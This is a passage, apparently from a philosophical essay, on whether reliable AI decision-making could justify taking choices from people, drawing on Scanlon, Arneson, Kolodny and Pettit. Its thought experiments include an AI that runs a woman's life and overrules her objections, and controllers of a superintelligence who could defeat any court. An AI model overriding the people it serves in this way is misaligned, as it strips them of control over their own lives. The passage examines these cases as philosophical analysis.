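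This last reply does not depend on instrumentalism. Someone who thought a vote was very valuable in itself could still give it up to save a continent, and think afterwards that she had lost a great deal. The reply also does not apply to a village choosing a watering schedule. The comparison with representatives is weaker than it looks, too, because voters can dismiss representatives. An instrumentalist will answer that voters need this power only because representatives sometimes govern badly.

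One of the methods he finds most promising is to give digital minds political rights and let them outvote us. That would keep elections, and perhaps equal votes. But unless the safeguards against seizures of power were very good, anyone rich enough to create digital voters could win elections.

Others suggest that a benevolent superintelligence would remove the reasons for having elections and the rule of law. Elections let people get rid of bad rulers, and a benevolent superintelligence would not be a bad ruler. The rule of law restrains officials because we cannot fully trust them. We keep to fixed rules even though they sometimes give results that everyone regrets, because we fear that officials would make exceptions for their friends. A superintelligence we could trust would make only the right exceptions. Rules also tell people in advance what they may do, but the superintelligence could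 answer each person's questions directly. Even some rights might become unnecessary. For example, many people would protect hateful speech only because they do not trust a government to decide what counts as hateful.

The part about predictability seems to me too hasty. If the AI tells a farmer in March that he may build a pond, its answer is useful to him only if he can still rely on it in June, after he has dug the hole. So the AI must sometimes keep its word even when it could make a slightly better decision by considering the question again. It would then be following something very like a rule, and doing so for the sake of the results.

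The argument also depends on the superintelligence being benevolent and staying that way. An instrumentalist would have good reason to fear a person or agency controlling it, because whoever controlled it could probably defeat any army or court that opposed them, and elections would continue only as long as they allowed it.

### A perfectly run colony

Suppose a foreign government rules an island through officials who are honest, hard-working, and better at the job than the islanders would be. The schools and clinics are excellent, and nobody takes the island's wealth away. The islanders can worship, publish and complain freely, but they cannot vote their rulers out. Arneson describes a similar one-party state, whose citizens keep nearly all their liberal rights and can petition the government. If the islanders want to govern themselves, and would do it somewhat worse, does the foreign government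 wrong them by staying?

One instrumentalist reply is that our reactions to imagined colonies come from real ones, whose rulers often claimed to govern for the good of the people they were robbing. Distrusting anyone who makes that claim is sensible, and the distrust is hard to set aside even when a thought experiment stipulates that the officials are honest. This may explain part of the reaction, but it does not show that the reaction would disappear if we really believed the officials were honest.

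Another reply is that being ruled is itself a bad experience. If the islanders feel humiliated every time they see the foreign flag, their humiliation is a result that the comparison has to include, so the colony was never perfectly run. This reply is often right about actual cases. It also means that an AI that ignored how people felt about being ruled by it would not be reliable by any standard that includes their well-being.

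But it makes the case against the colony depend on the islanders' feelings. Suppose the officials stage elections, secretly ignore the votes, and are never found out. The islanders are now proud because they believe they govern themselves. If the humiliation was the only thing wrong with the colony, the staged elections solve the problem, and are better than an honest handover of power that leads to worse schools. The officials might also find that skilful persuasion would cure the resentment more easily than self-government would. Yet the islanders resent foreign rule because they think they have a right to govern themselves, and learning that the officials had treated this belief as a symptom would probably make them angrier.

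An instrumentalist can avoid these conclusions by counting more than feelings among the results. Arneson stresses that his view leaves open the standard for judging results. The standard could include how far people live as one another's equals, in which case foreign rule counts against the colony even if nobody notices. But it might not be decisive. Arneson imagines a leader with no rivals who uses power to keep everyone else on equal terms, and suggests that this regime could come closer to social equality than any available democracy. If the standard also includes whether the islanders govern themselves, the process is part of the result, and it is no longer clear what the instrumentalist and the proceduralist disagree about.

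### A life managed against her will

Nora is 34, and an AI manages her life. It chooses her job, her flat, her meals and most of her evenings, and it overrules her when she objects. She has asked the AI to stop, even though her life goes better than it would if she ran it, judged by her own preferences about everything except who decides.

The argument from power over others gives no reason to refuse Nora the choice of her own job, because that choice gives her little or no power over anyone else. Brennan says that people have basic rights to decide for themselves, but none to decide for others. Arneson says that the guides on his mountain are not relying on paternalism, which restricts people's liberty for their own good. If the two novices could leave the rope and climb down on their own without endangering the others, he would be willing to assume that they were free to do so, even if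 it was a bad idea. So an instrumentalist about politics can consistently take Nora's side.

But if Nora's right to run her own life doesn't depend on her life going better as a result, then who decides matters independently of the results, at least in private life. The instrumentalist then has to rely on the difference between Nora's choice of job and a farmer's vote on the channel. They do differ, because a bad vote can ruin a neighbour's crop. But a farmer's decision to plant his own cherry trees is harder to classify if the trees need water that the neighbour could use.

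A more thorough instrumentalist would apply the same test to Nora as to the island. He could defend letting adults choose for themselves because they usually know their own tastes best and learn from their mistakes, but here the AI knows Nora's tastes better and the comparison already includes her learning. He could count her anger as a harm, and if it were bad enough, the AI ought to stop. Otherwise, he would have to say that the AI should carry on. He would also have to welcome a drug that made her stop minding, unless he thought running her own life was part of what made it go well.

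## The value of making one's own choices

Nora might want to run her own life for several reasons, only one of which is that she would run it well. In *The Significance of Choice*, the moral philosopher Scanlon (1986) divides such reasons into three kinds. He starts from the idea that, under the right conditions, it is often good for a person if what happens depends on how she responds to the alternatives. He asks what *having* a choice is worth to her, whatever she then chooses.

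For Scanlon, choice has instrumental value when it helps people get what they want. It has representative value when they want a result to reflect their own taste, judgement or feelings. It has symbolic value when lacking the choice would mark them as less competent than they ought to be. He has changed the names several times. In 1986 he also called instrumental value "predictive", and his word for representative value was "demonstrative". "Representative" comes from his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which Voorhoeve discusses in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*. Scanlon calls the same value "representational" in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) and "expressive" in his lecture handout *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019). He does not claim that the three kinds never overlap, or that there are no others.

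### Ordering dinner

When Scanlon goes to a restaurant, he generally wants his meal to depend on what he chooses from the menu. The obvious reason is that he will then probably get something he likes. His order is in effect a prediction of what he will enjoy when the food arrives, which is why this value of choice is called "predictive".

This value is conditional, because it depends on the question and on the diner's state when he answers it. He may be drunk, or too eager to impress his companions with his French or with how much spice he can swallow. In the 2013 essay, he can't read the menu because it is in Chinese. The value is also relative, because it depends on how reliable the other ways of selecting his dinner are. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he might eat better if one of them ordered for him.

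Suppose Maya eats out 100 times. When she orders for herself, she enjoys 70 of the dinners. If the waiter brought whatever the kitchen wanted to get rid of, she would enjoy 40. If an AI that had followed her eating for years ordered for her, she would enjoy 95. Choosing for herself therefore gives her 30 more good dinners than the waiter's method and 25 fewer than the AI's. Maya is no worse at ordering than she was before the AI was available, but the instrumental value of her choice has gone from positive to negative.

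The 70% of the time that she picks well is an average across familiar and unfamiliar places. Perhaps two-thirds of her dinners are in places she knows, where she picks well 85% of the time, and the rest are in places where she can hardly read the menu and picks well 40% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time in both, it improves her chances by 10 percentage points in the familiar places and by 55 in the others. She might reasonably keep ordering for herself in the familiar places if she gets anything else out of choosing.

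She could also let the AI order and overrule it when she disagrees. Suppose she does this 20 times, correcting a mistake in 4 cases and turning a good dinner into a bad one in the other 16. She ends up with 83 good dinners, more than if she ordered alone but fewer than if she never overruled the AI. The assumption that the AI is reliable implies a result like this.

Choosing her own dinner can benefit Maya in ways beyond the meal itself. She may enjoy reading menus, or discover through a poor choice that she likes aubergine. If she stops ordering, she may lose the skill and be unable to choose well when the AI is unavailable. But these are all results, and letting the AI order may still have better results overall. If it does, and Maya values choosing only as a way to get what she wants, she has no reason to keep choosing for herself.

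### Choosing a present

Scanlon gives the example of wanting to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to pick something she likes. His reason to choose therefore doesn't depend on being the most reliable decider, and he would still have it if an AI knew her taste as well as she does.

The present has a special meaning because it shows that he thought the occasion worth his time, that he remembers and cares about what she likes, and perhaps that he has some imagination. A better present from someone else's shortlist would show less of this. Scanlon feels the same way about choosing the furniture and pictures in his flat and writing his own lectures, though he admits that a decorator, an art expert or a talented graduate student might do these things better. He would accept a somewhat worse result to do them himself, for the sake of their representative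 value.

The present does have to be good enough, however. Suppose Daniel gives his wife a wool scarf, having forgotten that wool gives her a rash. He chose it himself, but it shows that he wasn't paying attention. The value of his choosing therefore depends partly on his choosing tolerably well, but it doesn't require that nobody else would choose better. The value of the farmers' self-rule could have depended on either condition. With presents, it is fairly clear that only the first applies, and Daniel can still meet it when a reliable AI would choose better.

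Suppose an AI furnishes Daniel's flat with the sofa, lamps and pictures he would have picked. The flat matches his taste because the AI used information about him. But Scanlon wants such things to "be produced by and reflect" his own taste, imagination and powers of discrimination. Daniel's liking for green velvet can shape a room that somebody else furnishes, but he has imagination and discernment, in the relevant sense, only if he uses them. The AI can therefore satisfy him if he mainly wants a room that reflects his taste, but not if he wants the room to show that he has an eye for colour.

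AI advice raises the same problem to a lesser degree. If Daniel thinks of a book his wife loved as a child and an AI tracks down a copy, the present shows everything it would have shown without the AI. If the AI warns him that she already owns it, he avoids a mistake and can still come up with the next idea himself. But if the AI reads through her messages and proposes three presents, and he picks one, the memory and attention behind the present were not his, even though he was free to ignore the list. An adviser that decides nothing can therefore remove most of the representative value of a choice, and how much it removes depends on which part of the work it does.

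The AI may also affect people who never use it. A wife who receives the childhood book may wonder whether her husband remembered it or an AI found it in an old email. He did remember it, so the present still reflects his feelings, but it is no longer good evidence of them.

An influenced choice can still have these values. Scanlon argues in the 2013 essay that this holds even if heredity and environment caused all of a person's preferences, provided the choice is connected in the right way with the person's actual psychology. Brain stimulation would break that connection. An AI that tells Daniel how a fabric will wear preserves it, but one that makes him anxious about his taste until he buys the sofa it is promoting probably does not.

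Not every choice has representative value. Scanlon attaches even more of it to choosing his career and way of life than to choosing his furniture. He regards an unpressured choice about wearing a seat belt as trivial, though he knows that some drivers disagree. The value can also be negative. If a friend and a stranger were competing for a job, he might prefer not to decide between them, so that the result need not reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty. A much worse case is that of Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel whom a camp guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. Scanlon says it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because the result could not then have represented greater love for one child. In cases like these, an AI might help people by deciding for them, even if it decided no better than they would, though it would help less if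 they had picked the AI knowing what it would say.

Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, doubts that it always matters whether a person's fate reflects who she is. She imagines being in Pompeii the day before the eruption. She can have a horse, but will die falling off it, or she can shelter in a public bath house, where the volcano will kill her. She is not sure that dying through her own hopeless attempt at riding would be better. Scanlon can accept this, since he holds in his 2019 handout that the value of choosing depends on what the choice is about. But the example suggests that having chosen a result adds little to its value when the choice expresses nothing the person cares about.

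### Who loses the choice

At the exotic restaurant, Scanlon might prefer to order for himself, even though his friends would get him a better dinner, because he would rather not admit in public how little he knows about food, wine and foreign cultures. Choice has this symbolic value where people normally expect one another to decide for themselves unless they are not competent. In the 2013 essay, he adds that teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing their clothes. Symbolic value in this sense is narrower than what Nozick called symbolic utility, which an action can get from anything it stands for.

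The judgement of incompetence may be correct. In the example, Scanlon does know less than his friends, and he wants to hide it. So an AI that correctly identified who chooses badly would still face this kind of complaint.

But Scanlon says in his handout that symbolic reasons depend on social conventions. If an AI outperformed everybody and everybody lost the choice, the convention that adults make that choice themselves would probably disappear. Shop assistants once had to add up bills in their heads, and no assistant today feels belittled because the till does it. If nobody expects adults to manage their own pensions, a man whose pension an AI manages has not fallen below any standard that other adults meet. The change might still be unpleasant for people who grew up under the old convention.

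Whether being denied a choice demeans someone depends on whom they are compared with. Scanlon (2013) describes the value of choosing in terms of choices that "people like me" are expected to make. This phrase has to refer to adults in general. If it referred only to women when a woman used it, a country that let only men choose their own jobs would not demean women, because no woman would lack a choice that other women had. An AI that decides for every adult therefore demeans nobody in Scanlon's sense. If the AI's owners keep the choice for themselves, everyone else can complain of being demeaned, even if the AI would choose better than the owners too. They may also object to the owners' power over them, but that complaint is about hierarchy, not competence.

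Someone might feel humiliated that a machine has better judgement than the whole human race. Scanlon's account gives this feeling little support, unless people start to count AIs in the group whose abilities set the standard.

It matters whether everyone loses the choice or only some people do. Suppose Ada makes good decisions about her pension 90% of the time, Ben does so 60% of the time, and an AI would do so 95% of the time for either of them. The pension office hands the AI the decisions of everyone who scores below 80%. This rule officially classes Ben as a person who can't look after his own money, even though it seems sensible because he gains 35 percentage points and Ada would gain only 5.

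If the office took the decision away from Ada as well, Ben would keep his 35 points and lose the stigma. Symbolic value would then be a reason to give the AI more authority, which is an odd result for a value of choice. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on what Ada would lose. If she has views about which companies deserve her money, choosing her own pension has representative value for her. The office could instead send everyone the AI's advice privately and let them decide. That would spare Ben the embarrassment but help him only if he took the advice.

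The convention might also change without any rule. If nearly everyone follows an AI's advice about pensions, a person who insists on choosing one alone may look foolish, and symbolic value would then count against choosing without help.

### From a personal value to a claim

So far these are only reasons why a person might want a choice. Scanlon turns them into moral claims through his contractualism, the theory that an act is right if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would allow it. He thinks social institutions have to be justifiable in a similar way to each person they affect. People can reasonably demand the ability to shape their lives and obligations by choosing under reasonably good conditions. They could probably reject an institution that denied them this ability when it could easily have provided it.

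His example is a society without great economic inequality that needs some people to work overtime. It offers a bonus large enough to attract the volunteers it needs, so people who prefer money to leisure get the money. He says the scheme would be very difficult to justify if people had no choice. Suppose 200 people volunteer and 60 later regret it, whereas an AI could have picked 200 people of whom only 10 would have regretted it. The instrumental reason now favours the AI. A worker who still objects has to argue that how he divides his evenings between his job and his children is a large part of how he lives, so the decision should reflect his own priorities. That objection is serious, but it has to be weighed against the fact that 50 fewer people would have regrets if the AI chose.

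People will disagree about how much weight to give the value of making a choice. Scanlon distinguishes a choice's fully individualized value from its normalized value. The fully individualized value is what the choice is worth to a particular person, given how much she cares about the alternatives, how much she wants to decide for herself, and how well she would decide. It is the value she ought to assign beforehand to having the choice, given her own values and habits, and she may get it wrong. Normalized value is a rough ranking of kinds of choice that people use as a fair starting point when they argue about institutions. On this ranking, choosing what one wears and whom one lives with is very important, and choosing what other people wear or eat is much less important, although some people would disagree.

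Moral argument uses normalized values partly because nobody knows the individualized ones. According to Voorhoeve, the 1998 book also points out that considering everyone's particular circumstances would take a lot of effort and leave people less certain whether they had met one another's claims. A reliable AI could make this much easier. It might work out that choosing their own investments matters a lot to Ada and hardly at all to Ben, and let only Ada choose. But this would repeat the pension office's rule and stigmatize Ben in the same way. Even with perfect information, symbolic value is a reason for giving people the same choices. Scanlon also supports general standards because not everything people care about gives them a claim on others, and better information wouldn't change that.

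### When paternalism seems justified

Scanlon uses the three values to explain when it seems acceptable for the law to restrict people's freedom for their own good. He gives four conditions:

- People who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
- In the circumstances in which they would choose, having the choice is a very poor protection against that loss.
- They would lose very little representative value by not having it.
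- The tendency to choose wrongly is widely shared, so the law does not treat any particular group as inferior.

An automatic braking system that a driver cannot switch off seems to meet all four conditions. A crash can kill her, she often sees the danger too late, hardly anyone expresses their personality by braking, and the system singles no one out, since everyone's reactions are too slow. The AI that runs Nora's life meets the conditions much less well. Her choice of job has a great deal of representative value, a disappointing dinner is not a very serious loss, and she is singled out if she is the only person in her street whose life an AI manages. An instrumentalist had trouble explaining what was wrong with overruling her when the results were better, but Scanlon can explain it without assuming that she would choose well.

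The condition about poor protection is ambiguous once there is a reliable AI. Suppose people who choose their own medicines avoid a dangerous combination 98% of the time, and an AI would avoid it 99.9% of the time. Their own choices protect them well in absolute terms, but leave them with 20 times the risk they would face if the AI chose. Scanlon says instrumental value is relative, which favours judging their choices against the AI's, but he also says it must be "seriously undermined", which suggests that a slightly better alternative is not enough. If only the comparison mattered, every improvement in AI would make paternalism easier to justify wherever the stakes were high and people had little wish to express themselves.

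Scanlon thinks the bitterness about paternalism comes from cases where people dispute how serious the loss is or whether the choice is foolish at all. The law then labels people as less than fully competent when, in their own view, they just value different things. His 2019 handout lists disagreement as a possible further reason against paternalism. It then discusses "libertarian paternalism", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's proposal to steer people towards better choices, for instance in saving for retirement, without removing the alternatives. Chau (2024), in *Commentary on "Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice"*, argues that even reasonable disagreement is not significant here.

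Disagreement about values is a weaker objection to an AI that decides by people's own preferences than to ordinary legislation. If the AI enrols each person in the savings plan that best suits her preferences, it does not have to judge whether thrift is better than travel, as it would if it enrolled everyone in the plan that leaves them richest at 70.

### Can enough safety outweigh choice?

Many people think that some decisions belong to the individual and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify taking them away. Scanlon's theory may seem unable to explain this, because it treats having a choice as one good among others. He raises this objection himself and replies that the value of choice is distinctive because it is not purely instrumental, and that the demand for choice is independent of the demand to promote people's welfare and often conflicts with it. He adds that people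 would reasonably value certain choices especially highly, as Rawls argued for basic liberties. Finally, he argues that choice can seem more decisive than it is, because people overlook the safeguards and good conditions that are already in place when someone chooses and that help to justify the result.

These replies leave open whether a sufficiently good AI should take over any given choice. Choice can have a high value independent of welfare and still be outweighed by it. This may be a strength of the theory, since it is hard to believe that no number of avoidable deaths could outweigh the value of choosing one's own medicines. But anyone who thinks Nora should keep control of her career, however much better the AI would manage it, must either argue that the value of choice is very high or add something to Scanlon's theory.

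On a rival account, which Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, the act of choosing has moral force of its own, so someone who knowingly passed up a better outcome cannot complain about not having it. Scanlon tests this with the example of a town that has to dig up hazardous waste. The officials put up fences and warn everyone to stay indoors. One man never hears the warnings, goes for his usual walk and damages his lungs. A woman hears them, gets curious, climbs the fence and damages hers. She seems to have less of a complaint than he does, and on the Forfeiture View this is because she chose to take the risk.

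Scanlon thinks the important difference is that she *had* the choice and he did not. Scanlon adds the case of a man who heard the warning, forgot it, and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by. This man never decided to take a risk, but if the town did enough to warn him, he cannot complain either. The 2013 essay makes the same point with a gym that is closing down and will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. A member who gets the notice and forgets his tennis racquet loses it, although he never decided to give it up.

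This matters for an AI that acts unless people object. If it tells Maya that it will order her dinner at six unless she stops it, and she forgets, she has had the choice in Scanlon's sense. But notice is not enough if the AI plans to sell her house. Scanlon holds that where the stakes are very high, as in marriage or giving away a great deal of property, explicit consent may be the only sufficient protection. He does not take this to show that consent has a separate moral force. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) separates all of this from blame, because the question is what people owe one another after a choice, not whether the chooser is at fault.

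### When an AI knows who will choose badly

Voorhoeve adapts the story of the waste to show a weakness in Scanlon's theory. The town can send everyone a standard warning, but one person, Curious, will then go to look and ruin her lungs. Or it can send a more vivid warning that would keep even Curious indoors, but it can then afford fewer leaflets, and one uninformed person, Walker, will go out and suffer the same harm. Most people would probably choose the standard warning, because Curious could avoid the harm and Walker could not. Scanlon's explanation is that people in general have reason to value a warning. Voorhoeve replies that the officials know the standard warning will do Curious no good, since it only arouses her curiosity, so if the value of her choice lies in keeping her safe, she has received nothing of value.

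Voorhoeve instead considers the potential value of a person's opportunities, which depends on what she could achieve by choosing and on how strongly she is disposed to choose badly. Curious's opportunities are poor but better than Walker's certain harm, so the town should send the standard warning. If the town could instead cover the waste, so that Curious lost interest and Walker only coughed for a week, it should. The Forfeiture View would give the wrong answer here because it ignores how bad it is to be in a situation where one is likely to choose disastrously.

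Scanlon has defended his view by comparing a warning to a vaccine that works for 95% of people, when nobody can tell beforehand who the other 5% are. Everyone who gets the vaccine receives some protection, including those for whom it fails. In his *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), he argues that Voorhoeve's problem is really about how contractualism should deal with risk. Chau finds part of this reply hard to understand because it seems to rest on a moral difference between natural and artificially introduced probabilities, and notes that Scanlon himself calls it controversial.

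Stemplowska objects that we often do know who will ignore a warning. Most of us could name someone who will text while driving if he has a phone and a car. Warning him may protect him no better than telling a two-year-old not to eat a poisoned biscuit. She also objects that the warning causes the harm to Curious, which makes it more like a vaccine with a fatal side effect. Her third objection is that a lottery giving 95% of people a perfect vaccine and the rest a placebo would also give everyone a 95% chance of protection.

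A reliable AI would make the objection about foreknowledge much stronger. Ruth's risk of wrongful conviction was 1% only given what people could know before her trial, and the vaccine comparison also depends on ignorance. If an AI can name the resident who will climb the fence, the town can no longer tell her that the standard warning reduced her risk. The town has given her a choice that it knows she will misuse. The better AI becomes at predicting people, the less often an institution can say it has done enough for them just by letting them choose.

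But the AI also gives the town more options. It could send the vivid warning to Curious and the standard one to Walker, and both would choose to stay indoors. A true picture of damaged lungs would keep Curious's decision connected to what she cares about, while an invented story about armed guards would not. If no honest warning would stop her, locking her in would meet most of Scanlon's conditions for paternalism, since the loss is serious, having the choice does not protect her, and few people would value inhaling toxic dust as a way to express themselves. But it would fail his condition about singling people out. A higher fence would keep her out without singling her out, if the town could afford one.

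## Social equality and freedom from domination

When people lose a choice that an AI's owners keep, they may object to the owners' power over them, even if the AI decides well and no one thinks less of them. Two groups of philosophers have tried to explain this objection. Relational egalitarians attribute it to some people standing above others. Republicans, who take their name from ancient Rome rather than any modern party, attribute it to some people living at the mercy of others.

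### Equal shares are not enough

Relational egalitarians hold that equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, and only secondarily about how much each of them has. Elizabeth Anderson, who argued for this view in 1999, wrote that egalitarians want to abolish relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others, and want people to live together in a democratic community (quoted in Sparks and Jayaram 2022, *Rule by Automation*). Samuel Scheffler likewise describes a society of equals as one whose members "relate to one another on a footing of equality".

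Branford (2026) quotes Scheffler's phrase in *Dehumanising Borders* and illustrates the idea with two communities that live under separate domes and have identical resources. Dome A controls the only passage between them. Its people can come and go as they please, but people from Dome B may not enter Dome A. People in Dome B could object that their neighbours decide where they may go. A critic might say that the shares are not equal, because Dome A has an extra freedom, but people in Dome B could still make the same objection if Dome A sent over a swimming pool to compensate.

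In the village with the AI, every farm gets as much water as a vote would have given it. A relational egalitarian will still ask whether anyone controls the AI and, if so, what relationship that person has with the farmers.

### Why nobody should have a bigger say

Niko Kolodny argues in detail that this ideal supports an equal say. In his book *The Pecking Order*, reviewed in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp 2023), he holds that everyone has a claim against subordination, by which he means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. A hierarchy consists of differences in power, authority or regard, and slavery and caste are the extreme cases.

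Most differences in power are unlike slavery because something tempers them. A dentist gives her patient orders, but only for half an hour and only about his teeth. A shop manager has power over an assistant, but the assistant can find another job, and both may live under employment laws they had an equal say in making.

The state's power has few such limits. It reaches into most parts of life, hardly anyone can live outside every state, and there is no higher body where people could decide as equals how the state may treat them. Kolodny thinks this matters because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Unless something else tempers their power, those people stand above everyone else.

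If all the farmers have an equal opportunity to influence what the village decides, the farmer with the lower field cannot say that he is beneath a neighbour because she had more influence. The village may still employ a warden to open and shut the gates, but if the warden carries out the decisions of a body in which all the farmers have equal influence, that equality tempers his power over them.

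This argument avoids Arneson's objection that nobody has a basic right to power over others. Kolodny claims that it is bad for a farmer to be below his neighbours, not that it is good for him to have a fortieth of the power over them. The argument may also explain why Arneson's mountain example becomes less convincing when the climb lasts a lifetime. The guides' power is tempered when they give orders only for an afternoon, but they become the novices' rulers if the novices can never leave.

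Sharp raises the objection that a slave who helps a million fellow slaves elect their next master is still a slave, so an equal vote is not enough. Sharp answers for Kolodny that elections must also be regular and officials must have no more discretion than their office requires. Sharp leaves open the harder question of why people have a claim against inferiority. Claims to food or education rest on familiar interests, but Kolodny treats this claim as basic, and his theory may do little to persuade someone who doesn't already feel its force.

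The argument also supports voting less than it first appears to. Kolodny's 2014 version requires only that if a procedure gives anyone a say, it gives everyone an equal one. A lottery for military service meets this condition by giving nobody a say. Sparks and Jayaram point out that Kolodny sees an advantage in such procedures, because when people have influence, some may find a way to get more than their share. He also writes favourably of laws inherited from earlier generations, since the dead are not socially superior to anyone living. An AI that nobody controlled might be like those laws. Kolodny explains why no farmer should have a bigger say than another, but he gives much less reason why any of them should have a say. His 2023 book leaves open whether a society without hierarchy has to be democratic.

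Daniel Viehoff's account of democratic authority starts from a similar idea. Suppose the farmer at the top of the channel could block it and hold out longer than anyone else. If the village settled its disputes by bargaining, his position would shape every agreement, and the farmers would not be dealing with one another as equals. In a vote, his ability to hold out would give him no extra influence. By obeying the result even when they think it mistaken, the farmers stop unequal power from deciding how they treat one another, and Viehoff thinks this is why they have a duty to obey. An AI that ignored bargaining power could perhaps serve the same purpose as the vote, provided no farmer had more power over the AI than the rest.

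### When equality favours the better decider

Whether people are equals depends on what a government decides as well as how it decides, because laws about employment, poverty and discrimination affect who can dominate whom. Arneson's leader, who uses power to keep everyone else on equal terms, therefore raises the question of why someone who cares about social equality should want democracy if another kind of government would bring more of it. Kobayashi (2024) calls this the instrumentalist challenge in *Social equality and the conditional justifiability of political inequality*.

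Suppose 25 of the 40 farmers own their land and 15 rent from them. Every year the village votes 25 to 15 to let owners evict tenants without giving a reason. The tenants have equal votes, but they laugh at their landlords' jokes and don't complain about the leaking barn because they fear eviction. An AI better at promoting social equality would protect them.

Philosophers usually pose this challenge by imagining rule by experts. Experts are people, so their rule would place them above everyone else, and that loss of equality would count against the benefits of their better decisions. If nobody controls the AI, there is no such loss, so the challenge is stronger for rule by AI than for rule by experts.

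Kobayashi replies that full social equality requires both an equal say and a procedure that is good at preventing hierarchy. If a society can't manage both, it may use whichever procedure brings it closest to full equality, even an undemocratic one. It would still fall short, so it has a reason to work towards a democracy that performs well, for instance by educating its voters. On this view, equality can come in degrees. Children cannot vote, but they are closer to being adults' equals than they were when parents could beat them and send them out to work.

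In later work, Viehoff himself argues that social equality does not require equal political power. He imagines a chance meeting between two people from different nomadic tribes, which have long quarrelled over a hunting ground and can rarely talk. The two agree on some rules, and both tribes accept them. Nobody authorised the negotiators, and they had far more influence than anyone else, yet they don't seem to be anyone's superiors. Viehoff explains this by saying that a norm giving equal weight to everyone's interests justified their extra power. If so, unequal power that serves everyone's interests equally is not even regrettable from the standpoint of social status. Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, also denies that political inequality can be a form of social inequality, and argues that at most the two happen to go together.

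Because the negotiators met only once, by accident, Kolodny can say that their brief power is tempered. The example would be a better test if the same two people made all the rules for both tribes from then on. Many of us would then start to think of them as rulers, however fair the rules were.

### The benevolent master

A slave has a kind master who lets her come and go, marry whom she likes, and say what she thinks. He has never interfered with her and probably never will. Republican political philosophers say she is still unfree, because she does as she likes only as long as he allows it. They object to domination, which means being exposed to someone's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that person uses it.

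In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering with a person's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates her in that choice if he can interfere more or less at will. For example, an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about the government dominates her in that choice, even if he lets her say what she wants at election time.

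Almost everyone can interfere with somebody in some small way, so Pettit applies the serious objection only where the basic liberties are at stake. These are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. He thinks the law should protect everyone's basic liberties adequately and equally. Protection is adequate if it meets his eyeball test, which requires that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference because of the other's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so a timid man with secure rights passes it and a slave who defies her master fails it.

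Pettit and Kolodny agree about slavery but disagree about much else. Domination is always one agent's power over another person, whereas subordination can also consist in having less influence over third parties or receiving less regard. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) imagines a law under which the announced punishments are more severe and condemnatory for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, although both deter equally well. The law gives white people no extra power, but it treats Black people as inferior.

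They also differ over whether unequal power has to affect how people behave or feel. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, it subordinates someone only if it does, because the stronger person uses or welcomes it or because the weaker person submits. Pettit's example is Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who has power over his wife through law and custom. If Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted having this power, she might no longer be his subordinate, but he would still dominate her until the law changed.

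In the colony with the staged elections, the islanders never discover that the officials ignore their votes, so they do not feel inferior or submit to anyone. For Pettit, the officials still dominate them all along. Kolodny, by contrast, can object to the colony only if it is enough that the officials exercise their power, even without the islanders knowing.

Kolodny objects that republicans worry too much about what is merely possible. He says they must conclude that any group of people who could band together and overpower you already dominates you, in which case nobody is ever free. Pettit replies that an agent who is able to interfere with you is different from an agent who might one day exist. Drivers jointly keep to the rules of the road, but they don't collectively dominate cyclists, because they have no shared plan for attacking them. The same distinction applies to an AI. An engineer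 at the water board who can change the schedule whenever she likes dominates the farmers today. The possibility that a thief might steal her password is a risk, and its importance depends on how likely the theft is.

The difference that matters most for AI is about who or what can subordinate or dominate a person. Kolodny thinks only a human being can subordinate another human being, and that ranking a person below a company would be a sort of category mistake. Pettit accepts that companies and states cannot subordinate anyone, but says they can dominate people because they are agents with wills.

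### Replacing officials with machines

In a society governed by laws, officials still have to interpret and apply them. Sparks and Jayaram consider what happens when governments replace this discretion with automated systems, from red-light cameras to algorithms that decide bail and parole. They call this "rule by automation" and argue that both republicans and relational egalitarians have strong reasons to welcome it.

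A patrolman can let one speeding driver off because she is charming and fine the next because he is in a bad mood, so drivers have a reason to be charming. A speed camera can't dominate drivers, because domination requires an agent who can choose to interfere, and a camera doesn't choose anything. If cameras replace patrolmen, drivers depend less on other people's wills. They also live under one fewer hierarchy, since a camera is nobody's social superior.

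Republicans can reply with Pettit's argument that official discretion is harmless if citizends can contest decisions, if they have good grounds to trust the officials, and if the laws are under their equal influence and rest on reasons they can all accept. Sparks and Jayaram doubt this. American police may search people on "reasonable suspicion", and since the phrase is vague, courts and other authorities often defer to the officer. Even if the rule came from a perfectly democratic process and the officer means well, the person searched has still had to submit to the officer's judgement. Automation weakens a possible excuse for this, that laws cannot apply themselves and so someone has to use discretion.

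Unlike most arguments about process, this one favours the AI. A republican could prefer the AI even if it decided no better than the officials, and perhaps even if it decided slightly worse. So assuming a reliable AI does not always force a choice between better results and a better process, since in a tax office or on a motorway the AI might offer both.

The argument is easiest to accept for cameras. An AI that decides whom the police should search has to weigh each case, because suspicion can't simply be measured, and it may decide differently about two people for reasons neither could have predicted. Sparks and Jayaram say automation would make decisions easier to anticipate if the systems were transparent enough, but a system that weighs thousands of details might not be. The people searched would still not be subject to anyone's mood, but they would lose the other benefit of rules, which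 is knowing how to avoid being searched.

### The people behind the system

An obvious objection is that people design the system and switch it on. If a bank's managers build an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, the algorithm may just carry out their will more efficiently than their staff did.

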